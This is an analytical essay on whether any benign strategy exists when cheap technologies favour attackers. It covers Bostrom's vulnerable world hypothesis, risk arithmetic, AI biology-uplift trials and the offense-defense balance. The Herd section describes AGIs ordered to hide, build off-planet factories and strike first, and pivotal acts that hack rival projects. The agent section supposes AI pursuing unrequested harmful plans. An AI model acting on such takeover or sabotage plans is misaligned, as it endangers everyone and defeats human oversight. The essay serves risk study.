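# Offense-dominant worlds with small AI leads: does any benign strategy exist?

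## The dilemma and the terms needed to state it

Strategists call a field offense-dominant when causing great harm in it takes far fewer resources than preventing or containing it. Nuclear war is the standard example. No state can reliably stop a large missile attack, so the nuclear powers rely on the threat of retaliation. Since about 2018, a small literature has developed on what would follow if some technology favored attackers as much and were also cheap enough for thousands of people to use. Engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence are the usual candidates. The options are grim: governments could watch everyone closely enough to catch attackers beforehand, some power could police the whole world, or people could live with a high risk of catastrophe. Whether anything better exists depends first on three conditions, each of which rules out a solution that would otherwise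 be available.

### Three conditions

The first condition is that mass destruction takes few resources and the means to cause it are widespread. A capable actor is any person, group, state or AI system that could cause a catastrophe if it tried. When mass destruction takes a lot of resources, there are few capable actors. A nuclear bomb, for example, needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. Only nine states have such bombs and, as far as anyone knows, no private group has ever had one. Nine governments are few enough to watch, threaten and bargain with one another, which would be impossible for ten thousand strangers.

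Easy destruction would still be tolerable if defenses were strong. Almost anyone in a city can start a fire, but cities survive because alarms, building codes and fire brigades keep most fires small. Good enough vaccines, air filters or software security might contain newer threats in the same way, so that many capable actors could coexist. The second condition, weak defense, rules out this kind of protection.

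The third condition is that nobody has a decisive lead, meaning an AI advantage large enough to stop all rivals from building or using dangerous systems. The holder of such a lead could use it for a pivotal act, a single action that ends the danger from everyone else's AI. The essay *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* describes the usual version, in which a team with a safe AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that matches people at most intellectual work) forcibly shuts down every other AGI project. The essay rejects the case for doing so, but a leader who is far enough ahead at least has the option. Being first is not enough, since the United States alone had the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949 and the Soviet Union still built one.

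### Easy nukes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduces the problem with the history of nuclear weapons. On 12 September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction on the way. Bombs based on it turned out to need material that only a large industrial effort can produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a nuclear explosion had required only a battery, a piece of metal and some glass.

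Szilard tries secrecy first, but he can't get most of his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which spreads the secret. Suppose he persuades President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside government laboratories. Some of the physicists who lose their jobs guess the reason. Disgruntled employees leak the secret, spies report it home, and scientists abroad make the discovery independently.

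Taking away the materials would work no better. Nobody can run a civilization without metal. A government could ban glass and seize batteries, but shards of glass would remain for decades and some people would hide their batteries. After a few cities were destroyed, governments would probably try anyway, using informant networks, police raids on homes and summary execution for possessing banned items. Nihilists, extortionists and the merely curious would still destroy many cities. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can assemble a bomb, and the danger returns as soon as somebody relearns how to make sheet glass and generators.

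Physics makes nuclear bombs hard to build. Nobody in 1933 could have arranged for that, and Bostrom describes it as luck.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, the hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition, which has three features.

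1. States have limited capacity for preventive policing, that is, for finding and stopping a destructive act before anyone carries it out. They cannot make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
2. The world has limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems when vital national security interests are involved.
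3. Motives vary as widely as they do among people today. Many actors pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom names these few the apocalyptic residual.

Bostrom also defines "devastation" as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts over a decade. With roughly eight billion people alive, 15 per cent is about 1.2 billion deaths. As a share of population, that is more than double the toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less. Bostrom deliberately sets the bar below human extinction because he wants to know when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies, and he thinks a catastrophe well short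 of extinction could do that.

Easy nukes illustrate what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability: a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. A technology can qualify by making moderate harm extremely easy to cause, or extreme harm moderately easy to cause. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, terrorism would become much worse, but most cities would probably survive, and the technology might not qualify. If the same group could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, the technology would easily qualify, and Bostrom expects that civilization would last only a few years.

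The extremely easy case depends on how many people would attack. One person with a bomb cannot end civilization, but hundreds who each destroy a city might, even without a shared plan. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to a residual that no punishment would deter, which would be more than 8,000 people today. This figure is a guess, and the paper doesn't measure it. The moderately easy case hardly depends on this figure, because one willing team is enough.

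### Four ways to stabilize such a world

The hypothesis does not imply that civilization is doomed, since it describes what happens by default. Bostrom lists four possible ways to change the default:

1. restrict technological development;
2. ensure that there is no large population of actors with the ordinary human spread of motives;
3. establish extremely effective preventive policing;
4. establish effective global governance.

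He sees little promise in the first two. Halting technology altogether would mean stopping almost all invention everywhere. He thinks this is unrealistic, and that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does favour slowing particular lines of work, such as laser methods of enriching uranium, while speeding up protective ones. This policy, called differential technological development, can delay the danger but can't protect a world in which destruction keeps its advantage however far technology advances.

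Changing motives fails because even halving the number of willing attackers, the apocalyptic residual, would do little to reduce the risk. Where one attacker suffices, shrinking the residual helps only if it shrinks to zero. Where more are needed, nobody knows in advance how many, because a new weapon might let each attacker kill a million people or a billion. Bostrom therefore treats each order of magnitude for that number as about equally likely. Under that assumption, if the possibilities span *k* powers of ten, halving the residual lowers the probability of devastation by about log₁₀(2)/*k*. That is 10 percentage points when *k* is 3 and 5 points when *k* is 6, which agrees with his estimate that halving the residual would cut the risk by 5 or 10 per cent. Screening people does help in the early years of a technology, while only the staff of certain laboratories can use it.

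That leaves policing and governance. Policing would have to stop even people whom no penalty deters, and Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a monitored camera and microphone. Governance is needed because the fatal pathogen could be made in a single country that refused to police its citizens. As far as the hypothesis goes, Bostrom writes, one superpower would do if it were dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency, so governance need not take the form of a world parliament.

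Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He argues that it gives one reason for stronger policing and governance, but he declines to judge whether they would be good on balance. People often overstate the paper by citing it as a plea for mass surveillance and world government. Bostrom admits to saying almost nothing about the downsides, which he considers already well known. The economist Robin Hanson objected to this omission in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), arguing that anyone looking for unfamiliar benefits of more governance should look equally hard for unfamiliar harms. His objection to the method seems right to me, and it is the reason to judge any way out by its political harms as well as by the deaths it prevents.

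### Herd's version for AI

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. Herd supposes that we solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what its designers intend, and argues that disaster may still follow.

He argues that the first AGIs will probably obey whoever controls them, because people who run AGI projects like power and prefer their own values to everyone else's, and because building an AI that follows instructions looks easier than building one that cares about humanity. He then assumes a fairly slow takeoff, in which AI improves gradually enough that its first owners do not become all-powerful overnight. In that case, a pivotal act would mean hacking into rival projects to sabotage them and then monitoring the world for new ones. It could fail or escalate to nuclear war. Governments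 are more likely to attempt it than company leaders, who may lack the nerve, but a government's attempt would carry a greater risk of war.

If nobody acts, AGI proliferates and soon includes systems that can improve themselves. Herd likens the result to a prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which each player gains by betraying the others, although all would do better if nobody did. The game is played only once, so nobody can punish a traitor in a later round. An owner could order an AGI to hide, build factories underground or off the planet, improve itself and strike when ready. The first to do this probably wins, and decent people will hesitate longest, so the winner is likely to be among the worst owners. The outcome is extinction or a permanent dystopia.

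Herd holds this view tentatively. Two days after posting, he added that the danger now looked so obvious to him that the first groups with AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one. A commenter had meanwhile objected that a first attack strong enough to win would itself be a pivotal act, so two steps of his argument conflict. Herd also lists possible ways out. A few owners with similar values might act together, and nuclear deterrence has held so far, though only among nine states. He ultimately hopes the first holders of AGI will declare a worldwide moratorium, enforce it with as little force as possible and share the benefits widely.

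The two arguments differ in who attacks and why. Bostrom's typical attacker is someone no threat can deter, while Herd's may be rational and attack because winning removes everyone who could retaliate. Bostrom has a separate category for attackers like Herd's, the Type-2a vulnerability, in which powerful actors have the ability and the incentive to devastate civilization. Domestic policing does little against that danger, since the attacker may be the government that runs the police. Once AGI has spread to what Herd calls "teenagers and other malcontents", both kinds of attacker are present.

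### The dilemma as an argument

Put together, the two versions give an argument with six premises.

1. Some technology lets a small group devastate civilization, or lets many small groups do it between them without coordinating.
2. The technology reaches many capable actors, some of whom would use it.
3. Defenses do not stop or contain enough of the attacks.
4. Nobody has a decisive lead, so nobody can keep the technology from the rest.
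5. When premises 1 to 4 hold, devastation is likely unless someone finds and stops nearly every attack in preparation.
6. Only surveillance of everyone, backed by an authority that can impose it on every state, would find and stop nearly every attack.

Conclusion: people must accept both surveillance of everyone and a coercive world authority, or else accept a high risk of devastation.

The first four premises are factual claims, and evidence could overturn any of them. On the first, Hanson wrote in 2018 that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups were becoming more destructive. On the third, *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Otto and SammyDMartin, 2025) points out that an attacker needs to win in only one domain, if winning there is enough for a takeover. It still concludes that the overall balance between attack and defense is uncertain.

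The share of attacks that policing must stop, which premise 5 gives only as "nearly every", depends on how much harm one attack does. If one release of a pathogen kills billions, policing must stop every release. If each attack destroys one city and 500 people want to try, stopping nine in ten leaves 50 ruined cities, which is horrifying but may fall short of the 15 per cent threshold.

Premise 6 is the most open to challenge, because of the word "only". Bostrom claims that a *general* ability to survive whatever technologies are invented would require much stronger policing and governance, not that every dangerous technology would. Against a particular danger he recommends narrower steps, such as having a few closely monitored companies synthesize DNA for everyone else, or checking the backgrounds of staff in certain laboratories. He warns that such steps cover only some scenarios and may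 not last. But a society that knows which technology threatens it may need protection only from that technology.

### Three tests for a way out

A benign strategy must keep residual risk low without monitoring everyone or relying on a coercive world authority. If such a strategy exists, the conclusion is false.

Residual risk is the yearly probability of catastrophe that remains after all measures are in place. This risk compounds, so a plan that only gets the world through the next five years is not enough. At a constant 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe within a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year, it is just under 10 per cent.

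The surveillance test allows monitoring of particular places, materials and purchases, such as inspections of companies that sell synthetic DNA. It rules out recording the daily life of whole populations. A government would also fail the test if it built a system for such mass recording but kept it switched off until an emergency. Bostrom, who raises that option, concedes that it may make oppression more likely even if nobody intends to turn the system on.

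The last test allows treaties that states join by choice but excludes a body that can impose its will on any nation. Bostrom observes that an actor strong enough to impose its will on the rest of the world already amounts to a latent form of global governance. A company or state that used a decisive lead to shut down every rival might greatly reduce residual risk, but it would do so by becoming the coercive authority that the test excludes. Herd's moratorium is harder to classify because it passes if other governments join for a share of the benefits but fails if the first holders of AGI have to force them to join.

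## Counting who could cause a catastrophe and how often one would succeed

The yearly risk of catastrophe depends on how many actors could cause one, how often any of them tries, and how often an attempt works. Multiplying the three gives a simple model:

*r* = *N* × *a* × *s*

*N* is the number of capable actors, *a* is the chance that each one makes an attempt in a given year, and *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Their product, *r*, is the expected number of catastrophes per year. If attempts are independent and *r* stays constant, the probability of at least one catastrophe within *T* years is 1 − exp(−*rT*).

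Suppose that 100,000 people could cause a catastrophe, that one in a million of them tries each year, and that one attempt in ten succeeds. On average, someone tries once a decade, *r* is 1 per cent a year, and the risk over ten years is about 10 per cent. If the technology spreads until ten million people could do it, with nothing else changed, an average of ten people try each year and one succeeds. Reducing *r* to 0.1 per cent a year would then require stopping 99.9 per cent of the attempts that would have succeeded.

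| Capable actors (*N*) | Attempts per year | Catastrophes per year (*r*) | Risk over ten years | Share of would-be successes to stop for 0.1 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.1% | none |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 9.5% | 90% |
| 10 million | 10 | 1 | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

These inputs are made up to illustrate the arithmetic, but they show that "nearly every attack" in the dilemma's fifth premise has no fixed meaning. A police force could miss up to one dangerous plot in ten in the middle row, but only one in a thousand in the bottom row.

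If *N* started at 100,000 and doubled every year, the risk over the first five years would be 36 per cent instead of 5.

The line between *N* and *s* is partly a matter of convention. A thousand novices who would each succeed once in ten thousand tries add as much risk as one expert who would succeed once in ten, if all of them are equally likely to try. So it makes little sense to ask whether novices are "capable" without also asking how likely they are to succeed.

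### Sotos's model of how long civilizations last

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, built nearly the same model to explain why astronomers see no sign of other civilizations. *E* is the number of people, groups or states that control a means to end civilization, and *P* is the yearly chance that a given one of them uses it. He assumes the means never fails, so *s* is 1. The probability that a civilization survives *y* years is (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*), which for small *P* is almost exactly exp(−*EPy*). The median survival time is about 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years.

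For nuclear weapons, Sotos puts *E* at about 2, the leaders of the United States and Russia. A median of 1,000 years then requires each leader to have less than a 0.035 per cent chance per year of starting the final war. For biotechnology, he estimates how many people might be able to exploit some future genetic technique by counting author names on scientific papers. PubMed, the main database of biomedical research, held about 585,000 publications on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015, with more than 1.5 million author names. About 180,000 names appeared on five or more papers. Sotos concedes that far fewer people engineer organisms.

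He concludes that the median survival time of human civilization is decades to centuries, even on optimistic assumptions about psychology. This depends heavily on *P*, which he does not measure and which can't be inferred from the author count. With 180,000 capable people, the median is about 39 years if *P* is one in ten million and about 3,900 years if it is one in a billion.

A long median also doesn't rule out a near-term problem. With ten thousand capable people and a *P* of one in ten million, the median is about 700 years, but the cumulative risk reaches 1 per cent after ten years. Sotos suggests comparing that shorter period with the time needed to develop a defense, which seems a better guide for policy than the median.

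Sotos adds that if *P* varies around its average, survival is even less likely than his formula implies. This is true when some people are more dangerous than others, though the effect is tiny. Doubt about the average itself raises the estimated chance of survival. If *r* is certainly 1 per cent a year, the risk over a century is 63 per cent. If *r* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9 per cent, which also averages 1 per cent, the risk is 47 per cent, because there is an even chance that the world is fairly safe.

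### Why halving the number of attackers might achieve little

In the rate model, halving *a* halves *r*. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, which is consistent with the model because he is reasoning about a technology whose power nobody knows yet.

When *r* is low, halving it nearly halves the risk, for example from 9.5 to 4.9 per cent over ten years. But when *r* is one catastrophe a year, halving it leaves the ten-year risk above 99 per cent. Bostrom cannot tell in advance which kind of world a new technology would create. On his assumptions, only a few of the possible worlds are close enough to the line between survival and devastation for halving the residual to decide the outcome.

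The argument depends on ignorance of the rate, so it weakens as knowledge improves. Halving the number of attackers would greatly help a society that knew its rate was about 1 per cent a year. A society that knows almost nothing about its rate should prefer measures that cut *N*, *a* or *s* by factors of ten or a hundred, so it matters how much anyone knows about these three terms.

### How many people could do it

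The price of synthetic DNA fell from several dollars per letter in the early 2000s to less than ten cents by the late 2010s. The price of AI at a fixed level of ability has fallen much faster. According to Stanford's AI Index Report for 2025, the cost of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, on a standard knowledge test fell about 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

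Lower prices increase the number of capable actors only if a lack of money was holding people back. In biology, skill may be the larger obstacle, and researchers disagree about how much of it AI can supply.

AI looks very helpful in written and computer-based tests. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices computer-based biology problems. Novices with access to large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI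 Safety Report 2026* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons.

Laboratory work is harder to test. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest public trial so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that resemble stages in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged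 the results did not know who had used AI.

The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent), a difference that chance could easily explain.

This null result is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers planned the trial assuming success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest hindrance and a substantial benefit. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate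 steps they tracked. However, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

Even the top of that interval is small compared with the other uncertainties in the model. If the trial is a fair guide, the AI of mid-2025 did not raise the number of capable people from thousands to millions. The trial also did not show that one novice in twenty is a capable actor, because the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the work, and let people do the tasks separately. An attacker would have to arrange all of that without attracting attention.

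The more serious problem is the age of the models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks with colleagues at the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND. They found that the models had often given wrong advice on a planning step that needs no manual skill, and that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. Of the 29 people in the AI group who reached the hands-on stage of that task with a workable plan, 12 succeeded. Those 29 were probably more able than the average participant, so this figure may overstate how well novices in general would do. It still suggests that poor manual skill explains less of the failure than the original result implied.

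In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and other SecureBio scientists go further and argue that laboratory inexperience can't be relied on to prevent misuse, because the simplest routes need only basic skills. This is expert judgment, and it can't replace a trial. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, or one that measures how much AI helps experienced biologists. The second gap may matter more, since people with some training need less help to become dangerous.

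### When AI agents count as actors

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes agents that can increasingly do some biological design work on their own, which lets more people use specialised tools and lets experts test many more designs. In the model, wider access raises *N* and more testing raises *s*.

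Automation is reaching physical work more slowly. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (2026), Turner discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where agents turn plain-language requests into experiments. People built and stocked the lab, fixed some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations did not involve living cells, and Turner notes that they do not establish that a novice could do dangerous work there.

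In all these cases a person still decides what to do. An AI agent adds to *N* in its own right only if it pursues a harmful plan that nobody asked for and has the means to carry it out. Sotos allowed for this when he wrote that machine intelligences could count towards *E*, but Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself.

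Counting such agents would be difficult because copies of one model are not independent. Suppose a million agents each have a one-in-a-million chance of attempting an attack in a given year. The average is one attempt a year whether or not the agents are independent. If they differ as people do, the chance of at least one attempt is 63 per cent. If they are identical copies that can go wrong only through a shared flaw, the chance is one in a million, but all of them would then attack at once, which might overwhelm a defense that copes well with one attacker a year.

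### Who has tried, and what stopped them

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known private group to have sought weapons of mass destruction and used what it made. In the early 1990s it had thousands of members, including trained scientists, and a great deal of money. Its members released biological agents in and around Tokyo several times, apparently without killing anyone. Neighbours complained about the stench from one attempt in 1993, but the officials who investigated did not realise what was happening. The cult's nerve gas attacks were deadlier. One killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, and another, on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands.

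Aum's incompetence did more than the police to limit casualties. Its biological material was ineffective, and a plant meant to mass-produce nerve gas never worked properly. By early 1995 the police suspected the cult and were planning a raid. Aum rushed the subway attack to try to disrupt the investigation, and the police carried out the raid two days later.

Al-Qaeda also sought biological and nuclear weapons, and Bostrom thinks both groups would probably have used them. The invasion of Afghanistan in 2001 and a series of arrests cut short al-Qaeda's biological work. That autumn someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army biodefense laboratory. He died before any trial, and some experts still doubt the conclusion. If the FBI was right, the attacker needed no help with the science and already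 had the material.

These cases allow a very crude estimate of *a*, using Sotos's 180,000 regular authors as the skilled population. If one of them has carried out a biological attack in the past 25 years, the rate is one attack per 4.5 million person-years, or about two in ten million per person per year. Because the estimate rests on a single event, the 95 per cent interval is very wide, running from about six in a billion to a little over one in a million. The letters were also probably not an attempt at mass killing, and there may have been attempts that nobody noticed.

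Bostrom guesses that more than one person in a million would be willing to destroy a city. That is the share of people who are willing at one moment, whereas *a* is a yearly rate. If each of them waited ten years for an opportunity, the rate would be a tenth of the share.

The record is even weaker evidence about *s*. No attempt has caused a catastrophe on the scale that concerns Bostrom. Ten independent failures would still be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with a success rate of up to 26 per cent. Aum's failures were not independent, because the same few people kept making similar mistakes, and a single failure rules out almost no value of *s*. A knowledgeable adviser might also have caught some of those mistakes. If AI can now give such advice, the cult's failures are a poor guide to how a similar group would do today.

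The record of outcomes is too short to replace estimates of the three terms. Thirty years without a catastrophe show only that the average rate over that time was probably below 10 per cent a year. The rate could have been 5 per cent or 0.1 per cent, and the choice between living with the risk and accepting drastic remedies depends on where in that range it falls. The relevant skills were also rarer during those years than they are likely to become.

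### Where the multiplication misleads

The formula treats capability (*N*) and willingness to attack (*a*) as independent, but in practice people who want to attack will acquire the means. Sotos gives the extreme case of someone who learns the technology in order to end civilization, for whom *P* is 1. In his model, one such person is enough to end civilization within the year. When the technology becomes easier to acquire, the newcomers may therefore be more dangerous on average than the professionals who were already capable. Multiplying a larger *N* by an *a* estimated from working scientists would then give too low a figure.

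Attacks may also inspire other attacks. Bostrom observes that once somebody had destroyed a city by a new and easy method, people everywhere would know of the option. Suppose each attempt prompts *b* further attempts on average. If *b* is less than 1, the total number of attempts rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *b*), so *b* = 0.5 doubles it. If *b* is 1 or more, one attack can set off a series that continues until the authorities stop it or would-be attackers lack the means. Nobody has good data on *b* for weapons of mass destruction. A long period without attacks would offer little reassurance, because imitation can begin only after a first attack.

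Finally, the formula counts all successes alike, regardless of how many people die. Aum killed strangers with a nerve agent, which is a success by some standards but not if success means killing 15 per cent of humanity. An estimate of *r* means little unless it specifies how many deaths count as success, because the same technology can have a high rate for attacks that kill thousands and a negligible rate for attacks that kill a billion.

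Cooper's 2013 model, which Sotos summarizes, shows how much depends on this choice. Cooper assumes ten billion people, each with a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing a biological agent that kills on average half the population. He finds that humanity lasts 8,000 years on average before extinction, which he defines as a population below 4,000. But his starting figures imply about a thousand releases in the first year, so presumably only a small population, with few attackers, is alive for most of the 8,000 years. The first release of average lethality would count as devastation by Bostrom's standard, and it would almost certainly come within days.

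## Judging whether attack beats defense

The success rate *s* in the rate model depends partly on the attacker's skill and partly on how well everyone else can stop or contain an attack. Scholars of war call the relative ease of attacking and defending the offense-defense balance. The political scientist Robert Jervis made the idea famous in 1978, when he used it to explain why states that want peace may still fight, and others have since applied it to hacking, drones and disease. Scholars agree on the rough idea but measure it differently, and only some of their measures matter to the dilemma.

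### What "offense-dominant" can mean

The most common measure is cost. If a state needs $3 million worth of forces to overcome $1 million worth of defenses, the balance is 3 to 1 in the defender's favor. Other writers measure what share of attacks succeed, how much damage they do, or how much a country gains by striking first. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, adds coercion and inconvenience, such as having to remember thirty passwords, and doubts that a single definition is feasible or even desirable.

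These measures can give conflicting results. A fraudulent email costs almost nothing to send but nearly always fails, while a nuclear missile is expensive but would nearly always get through.

The dilemma depends on both success and damage, specifically the chance that an attack a small group can afford will cause a catastrophe, given existing defenses. Cost matters only indirectly. Suppose an attack costs $1 million and a defense that reliably stops it costs $10 billion a year. The attack is 10,000 times cheaper, which makes the field offense-dominant in the usual sense, but the defense would take only about 0.01 per cent of world output, so the world could afford it. Cheap attacks leave people helpless only when the defense costs more than they can or will pay, or when they have to buy it again for every new attacker or weapon.

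The gain from striking first matters much less to Bostrom's attackers, whom no threat deters, than to Herd's rational ones. This limits how far research on war applies here. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack, and concludes that they are worst off when offense has a moderate advantage. With a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be quick and less destructive. This is not reassuring about engineered pathogens, because someone who wants to kill as many people as possible has no reason to stop early.

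The same AI system can also favor attackers in one field and defenders in another, as Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) point out in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*.

### How the balance changes as both sides invest more

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) show that the balance can depend on how much both sides spend, as well as on the technology. They write the attacker's expected success as a function *F*(*A*, *D*) of the attacker's investment *A* and the defender's investment *D*, and ask what happens when both grow in proportion. Growth favors offense if doubling both investments raises *F*, and defense if it lowers *F*.

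One of their examples concerns zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose that a program has *N* flaws, that each side searches at random, and that one unit of effort finds one flaw. The defender repairs every flaw it finds. An attacker who has found *A* flaws can use only those that the defender missed, which on average is a fraction (*N* − *D*)/*N* of them. As long as neither side's effort exceeds *N*, the expected number of zero-days is

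*S* = *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, this gives:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the defender misses | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more zero-days. Beyond five units of effort each, the number of flaws both sides have found grows faster than the attacker's total, so the attacker has fewer zero-days. At ten units each, the defender has found every flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They also find it in a model of ground invasions, where a defending army leaves gaps along the border until it is large enough to hold all of it.

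The pattern is less reassuring if a single flaw is enough for a catastrophe. When each side finds nine of the ten flaws, the expected number of zero-days is only 0.9, but the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of having found the one flaw the defender missed. The problem is worse in larger systems. If a system has 1,000 flaws and each side finds 99 per cent of them, the attacker still has about ten zero-days. In this model, the defender is safe only after finding practically all the flaws.

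Some of the model's assumptions understate the defender's chances and others overstate them. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps the defender. But programmers keep adding new flaws, while the model holds the number fixed. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider the short-run effect of automated searching ambiguous, but they expect it to favor defense in the long run if defenders can find most of their flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds the more basic condition that companies must spend money on defense, because attackers gain if they are the only ones investing.

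Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together produce the pattern. Full protection at any one point must defeat attacks there. With enough investment, the defender must be able to protect every point fully. At lower investment, the attacker must be able to find gaps. Finally, the attack must fail if it is stopped at every point, but do real harm if it succeeds at any of them.

Missile defense probably doesn't fit this pattern, because enough interceptors to fill the sky would get in one another's way. If two interceptors are fired at each missile and each has an even chance of hitting it, a quarter of the missiles get through. An attack with 4 missiles then lands one, and an attack with 400 lands 100, so growth on both sides keeps helping the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens to future work.

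### When a better-equipped defender loses its edge

In the zero-day model, both sides have equally good tools. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why the biggest AI developers may keep better ones. Training a model of a given ability gets cheaper over time, so more people can build models with dangerous abilities. The same savings let the biggest developers build even better models. These developers would usually encounter a dangerous ability first, and could use their stronger models to protect everyone from weaker ones, for example by finding software flaws before other people do.

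That advantage shrinks in a field with a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model adds little of practical use. Software that reads handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra spending has brought almost no improvement since. Once the leader reaches such a ceiling, everyone else can catch up, though the leader may still be able to run more copies of its model, or faster ones. If that advantage isn't enough, the outcome depends on whether the ability itself favors attack or defense.

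A ceiling can also help the defender. In the zero-day model, a defender who reaches the ceiling by finding every flaw is safe however good the attackers become. Biology may lack such a safe point. Pilz and colleagues suspect that biology could favor offense so strongly that even a large lead would not help, because an excellent protein-prediction model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one.

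### The case that the balance rarely changes

In December 2023, the writer Maxwell Tabarrok argued that history contains few large shifts in the balance between attack and defense. War deaths per capita show almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013, although armies went from swords to nuclear weapons. Computing power has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers have not overrun the internet. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without any visible rise in biological attacks.

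His tentative explanation is that every attacker is also a defender. Invaders have to hold the land they take, and hackers need good security of their own, so a new technology rarely helps only one side. He thinks anyone who expects AI to be different needs a lot of evidence.

In *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe replied that death rates do not measure the balance. An advantage for defenders can make a war longer and therefore deadlier, as in the First World War. A stable average also hides temporary advantages, some of which lasted long enough for one society to wipe out another, even if the balance later recovered.

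O'Keefe adds that the worst wars seem to be getting deadlier. On his reading of Tabarrok's graph, no conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 people per 100,000, but several did in each later century. A reader suggested instead that wars used to devastate one region at a time and now involve much of the world at once. The English Civil War, for example, killed several per cent of the local population but hardly affected the global death rate.

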